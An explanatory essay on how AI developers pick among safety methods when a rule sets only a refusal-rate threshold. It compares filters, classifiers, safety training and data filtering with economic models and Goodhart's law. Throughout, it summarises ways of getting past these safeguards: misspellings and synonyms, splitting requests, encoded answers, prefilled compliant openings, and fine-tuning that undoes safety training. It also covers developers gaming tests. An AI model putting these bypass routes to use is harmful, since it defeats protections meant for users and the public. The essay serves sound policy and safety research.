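# How AI developers choose among safety methods when a rule sets only an outcome threshold

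## What an outcome threshold fixes and what it leaves open

An outcome threshold is a rule that sets a measurable result, or bar, that an AI system has to reach and leaves the method to the developer. Legal scholars call this kind of rule performance-based regulation. For example, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse.

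A developer whose chatbot refuses only 70 percent of those questions could meet the threshold in several different ways. It could screen questions with a keyword list, so that any question containing a listed word gets a stock refusal and never reaches the model. It could use a second, smaller model (a classifier) to check each answer and replace bad ones with a refusal before the user sees them. Or it could train the chatbot further on many examples of forbidden questions and suitable refusals, until it refuses on its own.

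Each of these is a compliant option, meaning any method or mix of methods that meets the threshold. A keyword list takes few resources, while safety training requires data, computing power and checks that the model has not become worse at other tasks. All three might score 96 percent and so comply equally with the rule. But they would probably behave differently if someone misspelled the forbidden word, asked in Welsh, or downloaded the model and ran it without the filters.

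### Three families of rule

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has written much of the literature on how rules that set only an outcome threshold compare with the alternatives. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) sorts rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

A design rule applies to the acting stage and prescribes the method, as a law requiring every chatbot to run a keyword filter would. An outcome threshold applies to the output. A process rule applies to planning. It requires the firm to look for hazards, analyse them, write a plan and keep records, but doesn't set a method or a score.

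Process rules are less familiar than the other two, but they are fairly common outside AI. Since 1996, US regulators have required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where they can control contamination, choose their own limit for each point and document that they keep to it. Process rules vary a lot in strength. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but Coglianese and Lazer note that it does not require them to follow the plan.

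The types of rule overlap in practice. If only one method can meet an outcome threshold, the threshold is effectively a design rule. The Mercatus Center quotes a US court that observed in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights.

### The case for leaving the method open

The main argument for thresholds is that a developer knows its own model and costs better than any official does. If the state sets only the required result, the developer can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. Rules that prescribe a design also tend to hold back new technology. If a government had made keyword lists compulsory when chatbots first appeared, a firm with a better idea would have had little reason to build it.

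Since the early 1990s, presidential orders have told US federal agencies to specify performance objectives, rather than methods, wherever feasible, according to Lori Bennear and Coglianese's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2012).

This is a good argument, but hardly anyone has tested it. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, reported on a Harvard workshop where several regulators and researchers preferred thresholds to design rules in the vast majority of situations. The organisers then searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world for systematic studies comparing the two, but found none. Bennear and Coglianese still knew of none nine years later, and Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, again called the supporting reasons largely theoretical. The workshop also identified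 a drawback that is usually left out of the argument. Somebody has to search for the cheap method, and a small firm may prefer clear instructions.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, an outcome threshold is workable when the government can measure the result cheaply, and a design rule is workable when firms are similar and their technology is stable, so that one method suits them all. If neither condition holds, they see a strong case for a process rule.

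Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) clearly fails the condition for design rules. Whether it meets the condition for thresholds depends on what one wants to measure. Counting a model's refusals is easy, but it is hard to establish whether, over a year of use by determined people, the model would help one of them build a weapon. The Harvard workshop similarly distinguished smokestack emissions, which a monitor can read continuously, from rare disasters, which regulators can only predict. One participant worried that firms would interpret their own predictions too kindly, and called this "legitimate self-delusion". A refusal test measures behavior directly, much as a monitor measures emissions, but regulators and companies often want to use the result as evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

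### The choices inside a threshold rule

Two rules that both set a 95 percent threshold can require very different amounts of work, because whoever writes the rule has to decide many things besides the number.

One choice is which property to measure. A rule can count refusals, harmful answers, false statements or differences in how a system treats groups of people, and the developer remains free to sacrifice whatever the rule does not count. New Zealand's building standards covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing. According to a study that Bennear and Coglianese cite, builders met the standards with cheaper materials that let in the rain, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every question would score 100 percent on a test of whether it refuses forbidden ones. The Chinese standard prevents this by also requiring that the model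 refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it ought to answer.

Somebody also has to choose the test questions. With any finite set, a developer can do well on the topics, languages and phrasings it covers and badly on others. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives a physical example. US regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that met the standard turned out to put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

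It also matters who writes the questions. A developer that writes them decides how hard its own test is. If a regulator writes and publishes them, the developer can train on them, either on purpose or because they end up in the web text it collects. A held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen or trained on, prevents both problems, though the developer can still guess what the questions will look like.

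Whoever runs the test, which may be the developer, also chooses the settings, the wording of the instructions, the person or program that grades doubtful answers, and how hard to try to make the model fail. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, promised a low rate of answers to restricted queries without specifying whether the rate applied with or without jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are inputs written to make a model answer queries it was trained to refuse.

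The point of measurement is the place in the system where the output is tested. If the test applies to the answer the user sees, after all filtering, every method counts, and the developer can leave the model alone and buy a filter. If it applies to the model's raw output, a filter doesn't count, and the developer has to change the model itself. Testing the raw output sounds stricter, and it is probably the right choice for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove the filters. The choice is less obvious for a service that runs only on the company's own servers, because testing the raw output might lead the company to spend money on retraining when a good filter would have protected users better.

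The pass mark permits some failures and lets the developer decide where they occur. On a test of 500 questions, a 95 percent mark permits 25 failures, and all 25 can be on the same dangerous topic unless the rule sets a separate mark for each topic. The rule's author can base the mark on the level of risk that society should tolerate or on what existing technology can achieve. A mark based on existing technology gives no assurance that the failures it permits are harmless.

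It is easy to overlook how often the developer must repeat the test and how often it may. Suppose a model refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions in the long run, and each test uses 300 of them drawn at random. The model will reach 95 percent by luck on roughly one test in ten. If the developer may run the test five times with fresh questions and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to about two in five. A rule that requires only one test before release, on the other hand, leaves the developer free to change the model a week later without testing it again.

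Finally, whoever writes the rule has to decide what happens when a model fails. If a failing model cannot be sold, the developer has to take the threshold seriously. If the developer may fix the model's wrong answers and retake the same test, the easiest response is to fix only those answers. If failure has no consequences, the developer can treat the threshold as advice. Coglianese lists the burden of proof as another difference between such rules. A developer that has to show that its model passes needs better evidence than one that can wait for a regulator to show that it fails.

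### Why one score cannot show robustness

Robustness is how well a safety method keeps working on inputs and conditions the test did not contain, including deliberate attacks. The reason a single score cannot show it is simple enough to write down. Let *r* be the refusal rate on forbidden requests that resemble the test, *s* the refusal rate on forbidden requests that do not, and *q* the share of forbidden requests in real use that do not resemble the test. The refusal rate in real use is then

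(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*

and the test measures only *r*.

In a made-up example, two chatbots both have an *r* of 96 percent and a *q* of 30 percent, and both pass the same test with the same score. One copes well with unfamiliar requests and has an *s* of 90 percent, so in use it refuses about 94 percent of what it should. The other has an *s* of 20 percent and refuses about 73 percent. Whether the better one is the chatbot with safety training or the one with the filter is an empirical question that can't be answered from these numbers.

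The average also understates the risk, because *q* is not constant. Someone determined to get a forbidden answer will rephrase until they find a gap. For that person, *q* approaches 1, so only *s* matters.

One model's scores can vary widely across safety tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in ordinary chat, and 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version, when the user adds a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require software tools, the rate is 0.30. A threshold set only on chat refusals would have passed this model despite its AgentHarm result. Because the tests differ in both requests and settings, the gap does not isolate the robustness of any particular safety method.

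Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue more generally that fixed benchmarks miss how users interact with a system, what attackers feed it, and how models and data drift over time. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, add that combining several measures into one score hides the trade-offs between them, since a model can become safer in one respect while getting worse in another. They prefer several separate measures that constrain one another. This helps because each new test covers some of the unfamiliar requests, although some will always remain untested.

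### Where AI rules use thresholds

Few rules set numerical thresholds for AI, though such thresholds get a lot of attention. China sets them for generative AI. In the United States, people now apply a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines to hiring software. Under that rule, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

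Western law on frontier models mostly regulates process. Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend this approach in *Leashes, not guardrails*, arguing that general-purpose AI has too many uses for a uniform performance test and that the outputs of concern are often too numerous or too hard to define. They make an exception for narrow functions. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a regulator could require a chatbot to give out a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm. Refusing a list of forbidden questions seems to be another narrow function, which may be why outcome thresholds for AI tend to be set on refusal rates.

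The European Union's AI Act combines these families of rules. It bans some uses outright, and Article 9, which Coglianese and Crum cite, requires a continuous process of identifying, evaluating and managing risks for systems classed as high-risk. Gasser and colleagues, writing in summer 2026, describe further duties to report serious incidents and to monitor high-risk systems after they reach the market. A separate EU Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and California has its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

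METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on both and gives a fair idea of what they require. Its headings include model reports and their updates, who is responsible for which risk, and promoting a healthy risk culture. US federal agencies have similar duties when they use AI themselves. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 White House memo that requires testing under realistic conditions, an impact assessment and continued monitoring for high-impact uses.

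Process rules leave developers to decide whether to set thresholds, and companies have decided differently. xAI, whose *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declares compliance with the California act, had earlier set itself two thresholds. One was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries, and the other was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes both and calls them near-meaningless. xAI has since issued a newer framework, effective 30 June 2026, so the two thresholds are best read as a record of what the company chose in 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more procedural and describes itself as an outline of processes that can incorporate better evaluations as the science matures.

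## Why a pass/fail bar favours the cheapest method that clears it

A pass/fail rule doesn't reward a developer for scoring above the bar or for robustness, so any reason to spend more than a pass requires has to come from outside the rule. Coglianese made the general point in The Regulatory Review that firms will meet a standard in the way that suits them best, for instance by keeping compliance costs down, and that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with this. It becomes a problem when the cheap way of passing works badly on whatever the test left out.

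### The developer's choice

One can write the choice as a minimisation problem. The developer picks the method *m* that minimises

*c*(*m*) + *λH*(1 − *r*(*m*)), subject to *s*(*m*) ≥ *t*

where *c* is the cost of the method, *s* its score on the official test, *t* the bar, and *r* the share of cases outside the test in which the method works. (The letters *r* and *s* stood for other things in the earlier formula for refusals in real use.) *H* is the harm that would follow if the method failed on everything outside the test. *λ* is the share of that harm that the developer itself bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

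The test score appears only in the constraint, so passing by four points is worth no more to the developer than passing by one. Robustness counts only to the extent that *λ* is above zero. If *λ* is zero, the developer takes the cheapest method that passes, however badly it works outside the test. If *λ* is 1, the developer's own costs are the same as society's, so it would choose well without any rule.

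*λ* is usually below 1, because much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on users and strangers. Developers also share some risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calling safety "a collective action problem", since the overall catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. Each developer pays for all of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

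In this invented example, the bar is 95 percent and *H* is 100, in the same units as cost. Data filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training text. The order of the costs is meant to be plausible, but their sizes are arbitrary.

| Method | Cost | Test score | Success outside the test | Cost plus all harm | Developer's total, *λ* = 0.1 | Developer's total, *λ* = 0.3 | Developer's total, *λ* = 0.6 |
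|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 96% | 70% | 31 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Safety training | 3 | 96% | 82% | 21 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Deeper training plus data filtering | 8 | 97% | 93% | 15 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 12.2 |

All three methods pass. The filter costs the developer 1 + 30*λ*, safety training costs 3 + 18*λ*, and deeper training plus data filtering, the most robust method, costs 8 + 7*λ*. The developer therefore chooses the filter if *λ* is below 1/6, safety training if *λ* is between 1/6 and 5/11, and the most robust method if *λ* is above 5/11. The most robust method has the lowest cost to society, at 15, compared with 21 for safety training and 31 for the filter, but a developer that bears less than 5/11 of the harm will not choose it.

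Raising the bar to 96 percent changes nothing, because all three methods still pass. Raising it to 97 percent, which only the most robust method clears, can reduce success outside the test if the developer is able to extend its filter. Suppose one more unit of spending lets the filter catch the kinds of question it misses on the test, raising its score to 98 percent but leaving its success outside the test at 70 percent. A developer with a *λ* of 0.2 would have chosen safety training under the old bar (6.6, against 7 for the filter). Under the new bar it chooses the extended filter (8, against 9.4 for the most robust method), and success outside the test falls from 82 to 70 percent. This happens only if a filter is easier to extend than safety training, which may not be true, because developers can also train a model on test-like questions.

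The example also shows why it is hard to infer a developer's motive from its choice. A developer that picks the filter may bear little of the harm. Or it may bear all of the harm but believe, rightly or wrongly, that its filter works on 90 percent of requests outside the test. Given that belief, the filter would be its best choice at any *λ* up to 1.

### When effort moves to the measured task

Developers also must divide people and computing power between passing the test and everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

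With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured one rises and falls with

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the worker does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If both tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less than it would based on that task's value alone. If work on one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more than that.

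In an extreme case, it is best not to reward the measured outcome at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If the job is worthless without care, and every hour spent on speed is taken from care, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

In the case of AI, the regulator is the owner and the developer is the builder. The threat of keeping a model off the market gives the developer a very strong incentive to raise the test score. Whether that incentive does harm depends on whether work on the test takes effort away from work on robustness, which probably varies by method. Engineers who spend a month adding words to a filter can't spend that month on robustness, whereas safety training aimed at the test might also help the model refuse unfamiliar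 requests.

The zero-reward result also assumes that the builder gets some enjoyment from working and will do a certain amount without a bonus. A developer that would do nothing about safety unless forced doesn't fit this assumption, and dropping the bar would leave its users unprotected.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer indirect evidence, pointing to patterns of pay that fit the theory, such as those in American fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus on sales would have led those managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers.

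### Goodhart's law and its conditions

Goodhart's law is a more general version of the same worry. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four ways this can happen. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will miss better players who are shorter. In the extremal version, the correlation holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. For example, a chatbot with a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests may refuse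 everything.

Causal failures occur when somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as adding the test's own vocabulary to a keyword list. Adversarial failures involve deliberate gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A developer that trains its model on leaked test questions does much the same thing.

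Many measures remain useful after they become targets, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is overstated. Two mathematical papers study when this happens by treating the measure as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy, then examining the goal in cases where the measure is very high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme discrepancies occur. If they are common enough (a "long tail"), pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal or even harmful to it.

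Pushing up the measure works much better when the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the goal then keeps rising with the measure, although the correlation between them among the top cases falls towards zero. For example, if the goal has a variance of 3, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, about three quarters of a very high score comes from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large discrepancies go together with low values of the goal, so that pushing up the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

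Something like this happened with medicine bottles in the United States. Regulators set a performance standard for child-resistant containers, and manufacturers met it. But according to The Regulatory Review, the containers were also hard for adults to open, so many adults left them open, which increased the risk of child poisoning.

A developer facing a 95 percent bar takes the cheapest method that passes, and a method may be cheap precisely because it improves the score without improving much else. Even a quite ordinary score could therefore differ greatly from what it is meant to measure. Without this selection on cost, the bar should have fairly mild effects. Manheim and Garrabrant write that Goodhart effects matter more the harder somebody optimises the measure, and the pressure stops once the model passes, unlike in a contest for the highest score. The theorems don't cover the effect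 of selecting on cost because they assume selection on the measure alone.

### Scores just above the pass mark

Under a pass/fail rule, a developer benefits from a higher score only if it takes the developer over the bar. If the bar is 95 percent, a developer at 94 may lose its whole market for falling one point short, while a developer at 95 gains nothing from another point, even if the point would cost both the same. Developers that would otherwise have scored slightly below the bar therefore push up to it and stop. Those already well above it stay where they are, and those far below may find that passing costs more than the product earns and give up. The scores should then show a gap just below the bar and a cluster just above it.

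Models should cluster slightly above the bar because test results vary by chance. On a test of 300 questions drawn at random, a model with a long-run refusal rate of exactly 95 percent reaches a 95 percent bar only a little more than half the time. It needs a long-run rate of about 96.7 percent to pass nineteen times out of twenty. A developer that can retake the test needs a smaller margin.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds the same behavior in a formal model with no element of chance. In the basic version, the final developer meets the safety floor exactly whenever the floor is above the level it would otherwise choose. But firms exceed the floor when the model adds performance and assumes that work on safety makes work on performance cheaper, and vice versa.

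Nobody seems to have checked whether real AI safety scores bunch just above the bar. If they do, that would be only weak evidence of corner-cutting. A developer might stop there because further training would make its chatbot refuse innocent questions, and the Chinese standard limits such refusals too.

### How a weak bar can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues' main result is more surprising. A low bar can lead firms that were already above it to come down. Their model has a regulator and two kinds of firm. The generalist builds a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular trade. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives Harvey and Thomson Reuters as real examples of specialists, since both sell legal assistants built on general-purpose models. The game runs in this order:

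1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, or drops out, in which case neither firm earns anything.

In the simplest version of the model, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final level is 0.50.

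Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this floor, but the generalist can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to reach 0.49, because the specialist would otherwise lose the business. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, just enough to keep it from dropping out, and the product's safety level drops to 0.49. The result is the same if the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor, as Laufer and colleagues allow in their version of this example.

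That loss is tiny, but it can be larger. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the final safety level, by about a quarter in the worst case. Below 0.375 the generalist carries on as before, and a floor of 0.50 or above cannot backfire because it is at least as high as the old level. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both firms a share, some range of floors backfires.

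Regulating only the specialist causes the problem. With floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, the final level doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would have liked this outcome even without a rule, but neither could trust the other to spend the money.

The result depends on the regulator measuring safety perfectly and punishing any shortfall severely, and on the specialist being able to make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone. Perfect measurement is a poor description of AI testing. The assumption about the specialist is doubtful for some methods, because a specialist can't easily remove dangerous knowledge that the generalist trained into a model.

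Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider serving several competing firms and finds that a safety floor never reduces investment in safety. A floor below the level that firms would choose anyway has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their assuming quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

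The result seems to depend mainly on how a specialist reacts when the generalist does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so cuts by the generalist carry through to the final product and the generalist loses revenue. A floor protects the generalist from that loss. In Tsoy's model, firms top up to a fixed total with or without a rule, so a weak floor gives the provider no new way to save money. Both kinds of specialist probably exist, and neither paper has data on which is more common.

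### Reasons to pay for more than a pass

Tsoy's paper is also the best source for the case against the pessimistic view of thresholds. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose money and reputation when that happens, so they either train the model further or pay the provider more for a safer one. The provider therefore gains from safety even if nobody blames it for an accident.

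In the invented example above, such pressure can make the bar irrelevant. Suppose a chatbot with no protection would fail on everything outside the test. Even without a rule, its developer would buy the filter once the developer bore more than 1/70 of the harm. It would switch to safety training at 1/6 and to the most robust method at 5/11, as it does under the bar. Liability also works through *λ*, and Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents increase total investment in safety but reduce profits.

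In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because each hopes to gain on its rivals. But competition also leaves them with less profit to invest, so more of it can lower total investment. The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining over fees gives it only part of the value its spending creates.

A method also costs less per customer or rule when it serves many of them. In Tsoy's model, the provider's return on safety grows with the number of firms it serves, and if it serves enough firms, it may invest so much in safety that they don't need to add any. If a developer in the invented example faces four rules and needs a separate filter for each, it pays 4 in total. Safety training costs 3 and satisfies all four rules, so even a developer with a *λ* of zero would choose it, though that developer still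 wouldn't pay 8 for the most robust method.

Sometimes the cheap method is also the right choice. If the filter worked on 90 percent of requests outside the test, its total cost to society would be 11, lower than that of any other method in the example. Extra spending on robustness is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it costs.

These reasons apply most strongly to harms that are frequent, visible and modest, such as bad advice about a hotel booking. Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the larger the possible harm, the smaller the share of it the company can bear. Customers are also unlikely to punish a weakness that has not yet caused an accident, so for the rarest harms the test may be the only pressure on the developer.

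## The safety methods available, their costs and how well they hold up

The invented example assumed that the cheapest method protects least outside the test and the most expensive protects most. Since 2025 researchers have measured enough to check this, though mostly on small models and rarely with the same attacks on every method. Besides computing power, safety methods take staff time, cause delays, remove useful abilities from the model, and make the system wrongly refuse ordinary users.

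### An instruction in the system prompt

The safety method that takes the least work is to add a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to refuse dangerous requests. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes it along with each question, so the added sentences make a refusal more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that neither prompting nor filtering requires training. A developer could write the instruction in the morning and run the test in the afternoon.

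The larger drawback is wrongful refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective text to the prompt. With either one, the model refused under 1 percent of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points from the unprotected model's 12 percent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a bigger effect from a prompt that primed a model to refuse. The model refused 39 of 100 harmless questions with the prompt and 8 without it. The effect also varies a lot between models, according to *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), so a developer can't rely on someone else's figures.

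A rule that also caps wrongful refusals, as the Chinese standard does at 5 percent, might therefore fail a model that depends on such a prompt. Outside the test, the prompt is only text in the conversation, so a user can override it by writing other text, and anyone who downloads the model can delete the prompt.

### Keyword filters

A keyword filter can search the model's answers as well as the user's questions. Searching takes almost no computing power or time, and staff can add words overnight. Chinese services use such filters, as the next section describes.

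Lists of terms catch a lot of harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much, although for training documents rather than chats. In the material for the last phase of training, 9.4 percent of documents contained two or more terms from a list about dangerous biology. A classifier then cleared nearly half of those documents.

Figures for chat are less clear. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found rule-based checks the most prone to wrongful refusals, but its example is a filter that looks for statistically odd text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, two filters that looked only at the surface of the text blocked none of the 100 harmless questions. The rate of wrongful refusals presumably depends largely on how strict the rule is. Users can get past a word list with synonyms as easily as with misspellings, or by splitting a request over several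 messages.

### Classifier filters

A classifier filter estimates how likely a question or answer is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate is above a set level. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which started from a "constitution", a written account of what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic used the constitution to generate many artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the question, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate more examples. A developer short of time can use a ready-made classifier instead.

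*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. Attackers also found two general ways around it. They split a request across harmless-looking pieces, or they had the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built a classifier that checks each answer together with its question. This halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks but took 50 percent more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they first screened exchanges with a "probe", a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it answers. The probe needs thousands of times less computing than even a small separate classifier, and it passed only about 5.5 percent of exchanges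 to the full classifier.

The final system needed 3.5 percent as much extra computing as a rebuilt version of the old one. It refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.073 percent for the rebuilt version. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious jailbreak and none that worked on all eight target questions, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

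The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers had found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none by chance about one time in nine. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most questions in a field) for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Rathi and Radford (2026) are more pessimistic in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, writing that such classifiers can still be bypassed by jailbreaks that are easy to find.

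A successful jailbreak can still make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of these disguises to ask Claude Opus 4 hard science questions, its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other.

The refusal rate can be much higher than 0.05 percent when harmless questions resemble harmful ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a system with a guard model refused 26 of the 100 harmless questions of this kind, compared with 8 without protection. Most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons, but a biology student probably faces a refusal rate between 0.05 and 26 percent.

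### Safety training on example refusals

For safety training, the developer usually combines example refusals with examples of helpful answers to harmless requests. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its answers resemble the examples. Many developers add a stage in which people or another model score its answers. This requires data, computing power, retesting and access to the training system. A developer that already has the data could probably do it in days or weeks.

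Ordinary safety training is often enough to pass a simple test. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested eight small chat models, with no added protection, on plain harmful requests. Six refused more than 95 percent of the requests, while the worst, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, refused 57 percent.

These scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) compared three models that all refused nearly every direct request. An attacker could easily get two of them, including one with standard safety training, to comply by optimising the wording of the request or supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. One explanation in the literature is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that has started to comply continues. The paper also cites earlier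 work in which fine-tuning (further training) on as few as ten harmful examples undid a model's safety training.

Safety training can also have the same faults as a keyword list. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that trained models often refuse harmless questions because of superficial cues such as safety-related keywords.

### Training against attacks

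A developer can also have people or programs attack the model, add the successful attacks to its training data paired with safe answers, and repeat the process. This costs more than ordinary safety training because the developer has to keep producing attacks. The training helps mainly against attacks that resemble those in the data. The standard model in Li and colleagues' comparison had been trained on a mixture that included WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, but attacks still succeeded against it.

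More elaborate training methods change the model's internal activity. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights that scramble this activity when the model processes harmful material and leave it alone otherwise. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activity to provoke bad answers, then trains the model to behave well anyway.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking with and without latent adversarial training, using questions about biology related to weapons. Both versions suppressed the model's knowledge of the subject roughly as well as removing the material from its training data did. They also stopped the model from using dangerous information that a user pasted into the prompt. But fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could remove this safeguard by accident.

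### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Data filtering takes place before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues' full procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms and keeps the roughly 92 percent that contain fewer than two.
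3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it rates as dangerous.
4. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.

For most of their data, they skipped the third step and discarded everything the list caught.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent of the computing that went into training, and the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights each, did no worse than unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on dangerous biology, over ten times more than models with protection added after pretraining could withstand. This attack took 17 hours on two chips, so the computing required would be little obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think good text may be harder to get than computing, since the dataset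 they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for filtering. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to a billion weights. After filtering, the largest model had to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi then added a suppression step after every fifty ordinary training steps, which pushed the model to predict some of the removed documents worse. This raised the amount of medical text needed about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still about 0.01 percent of the text the model trained on.

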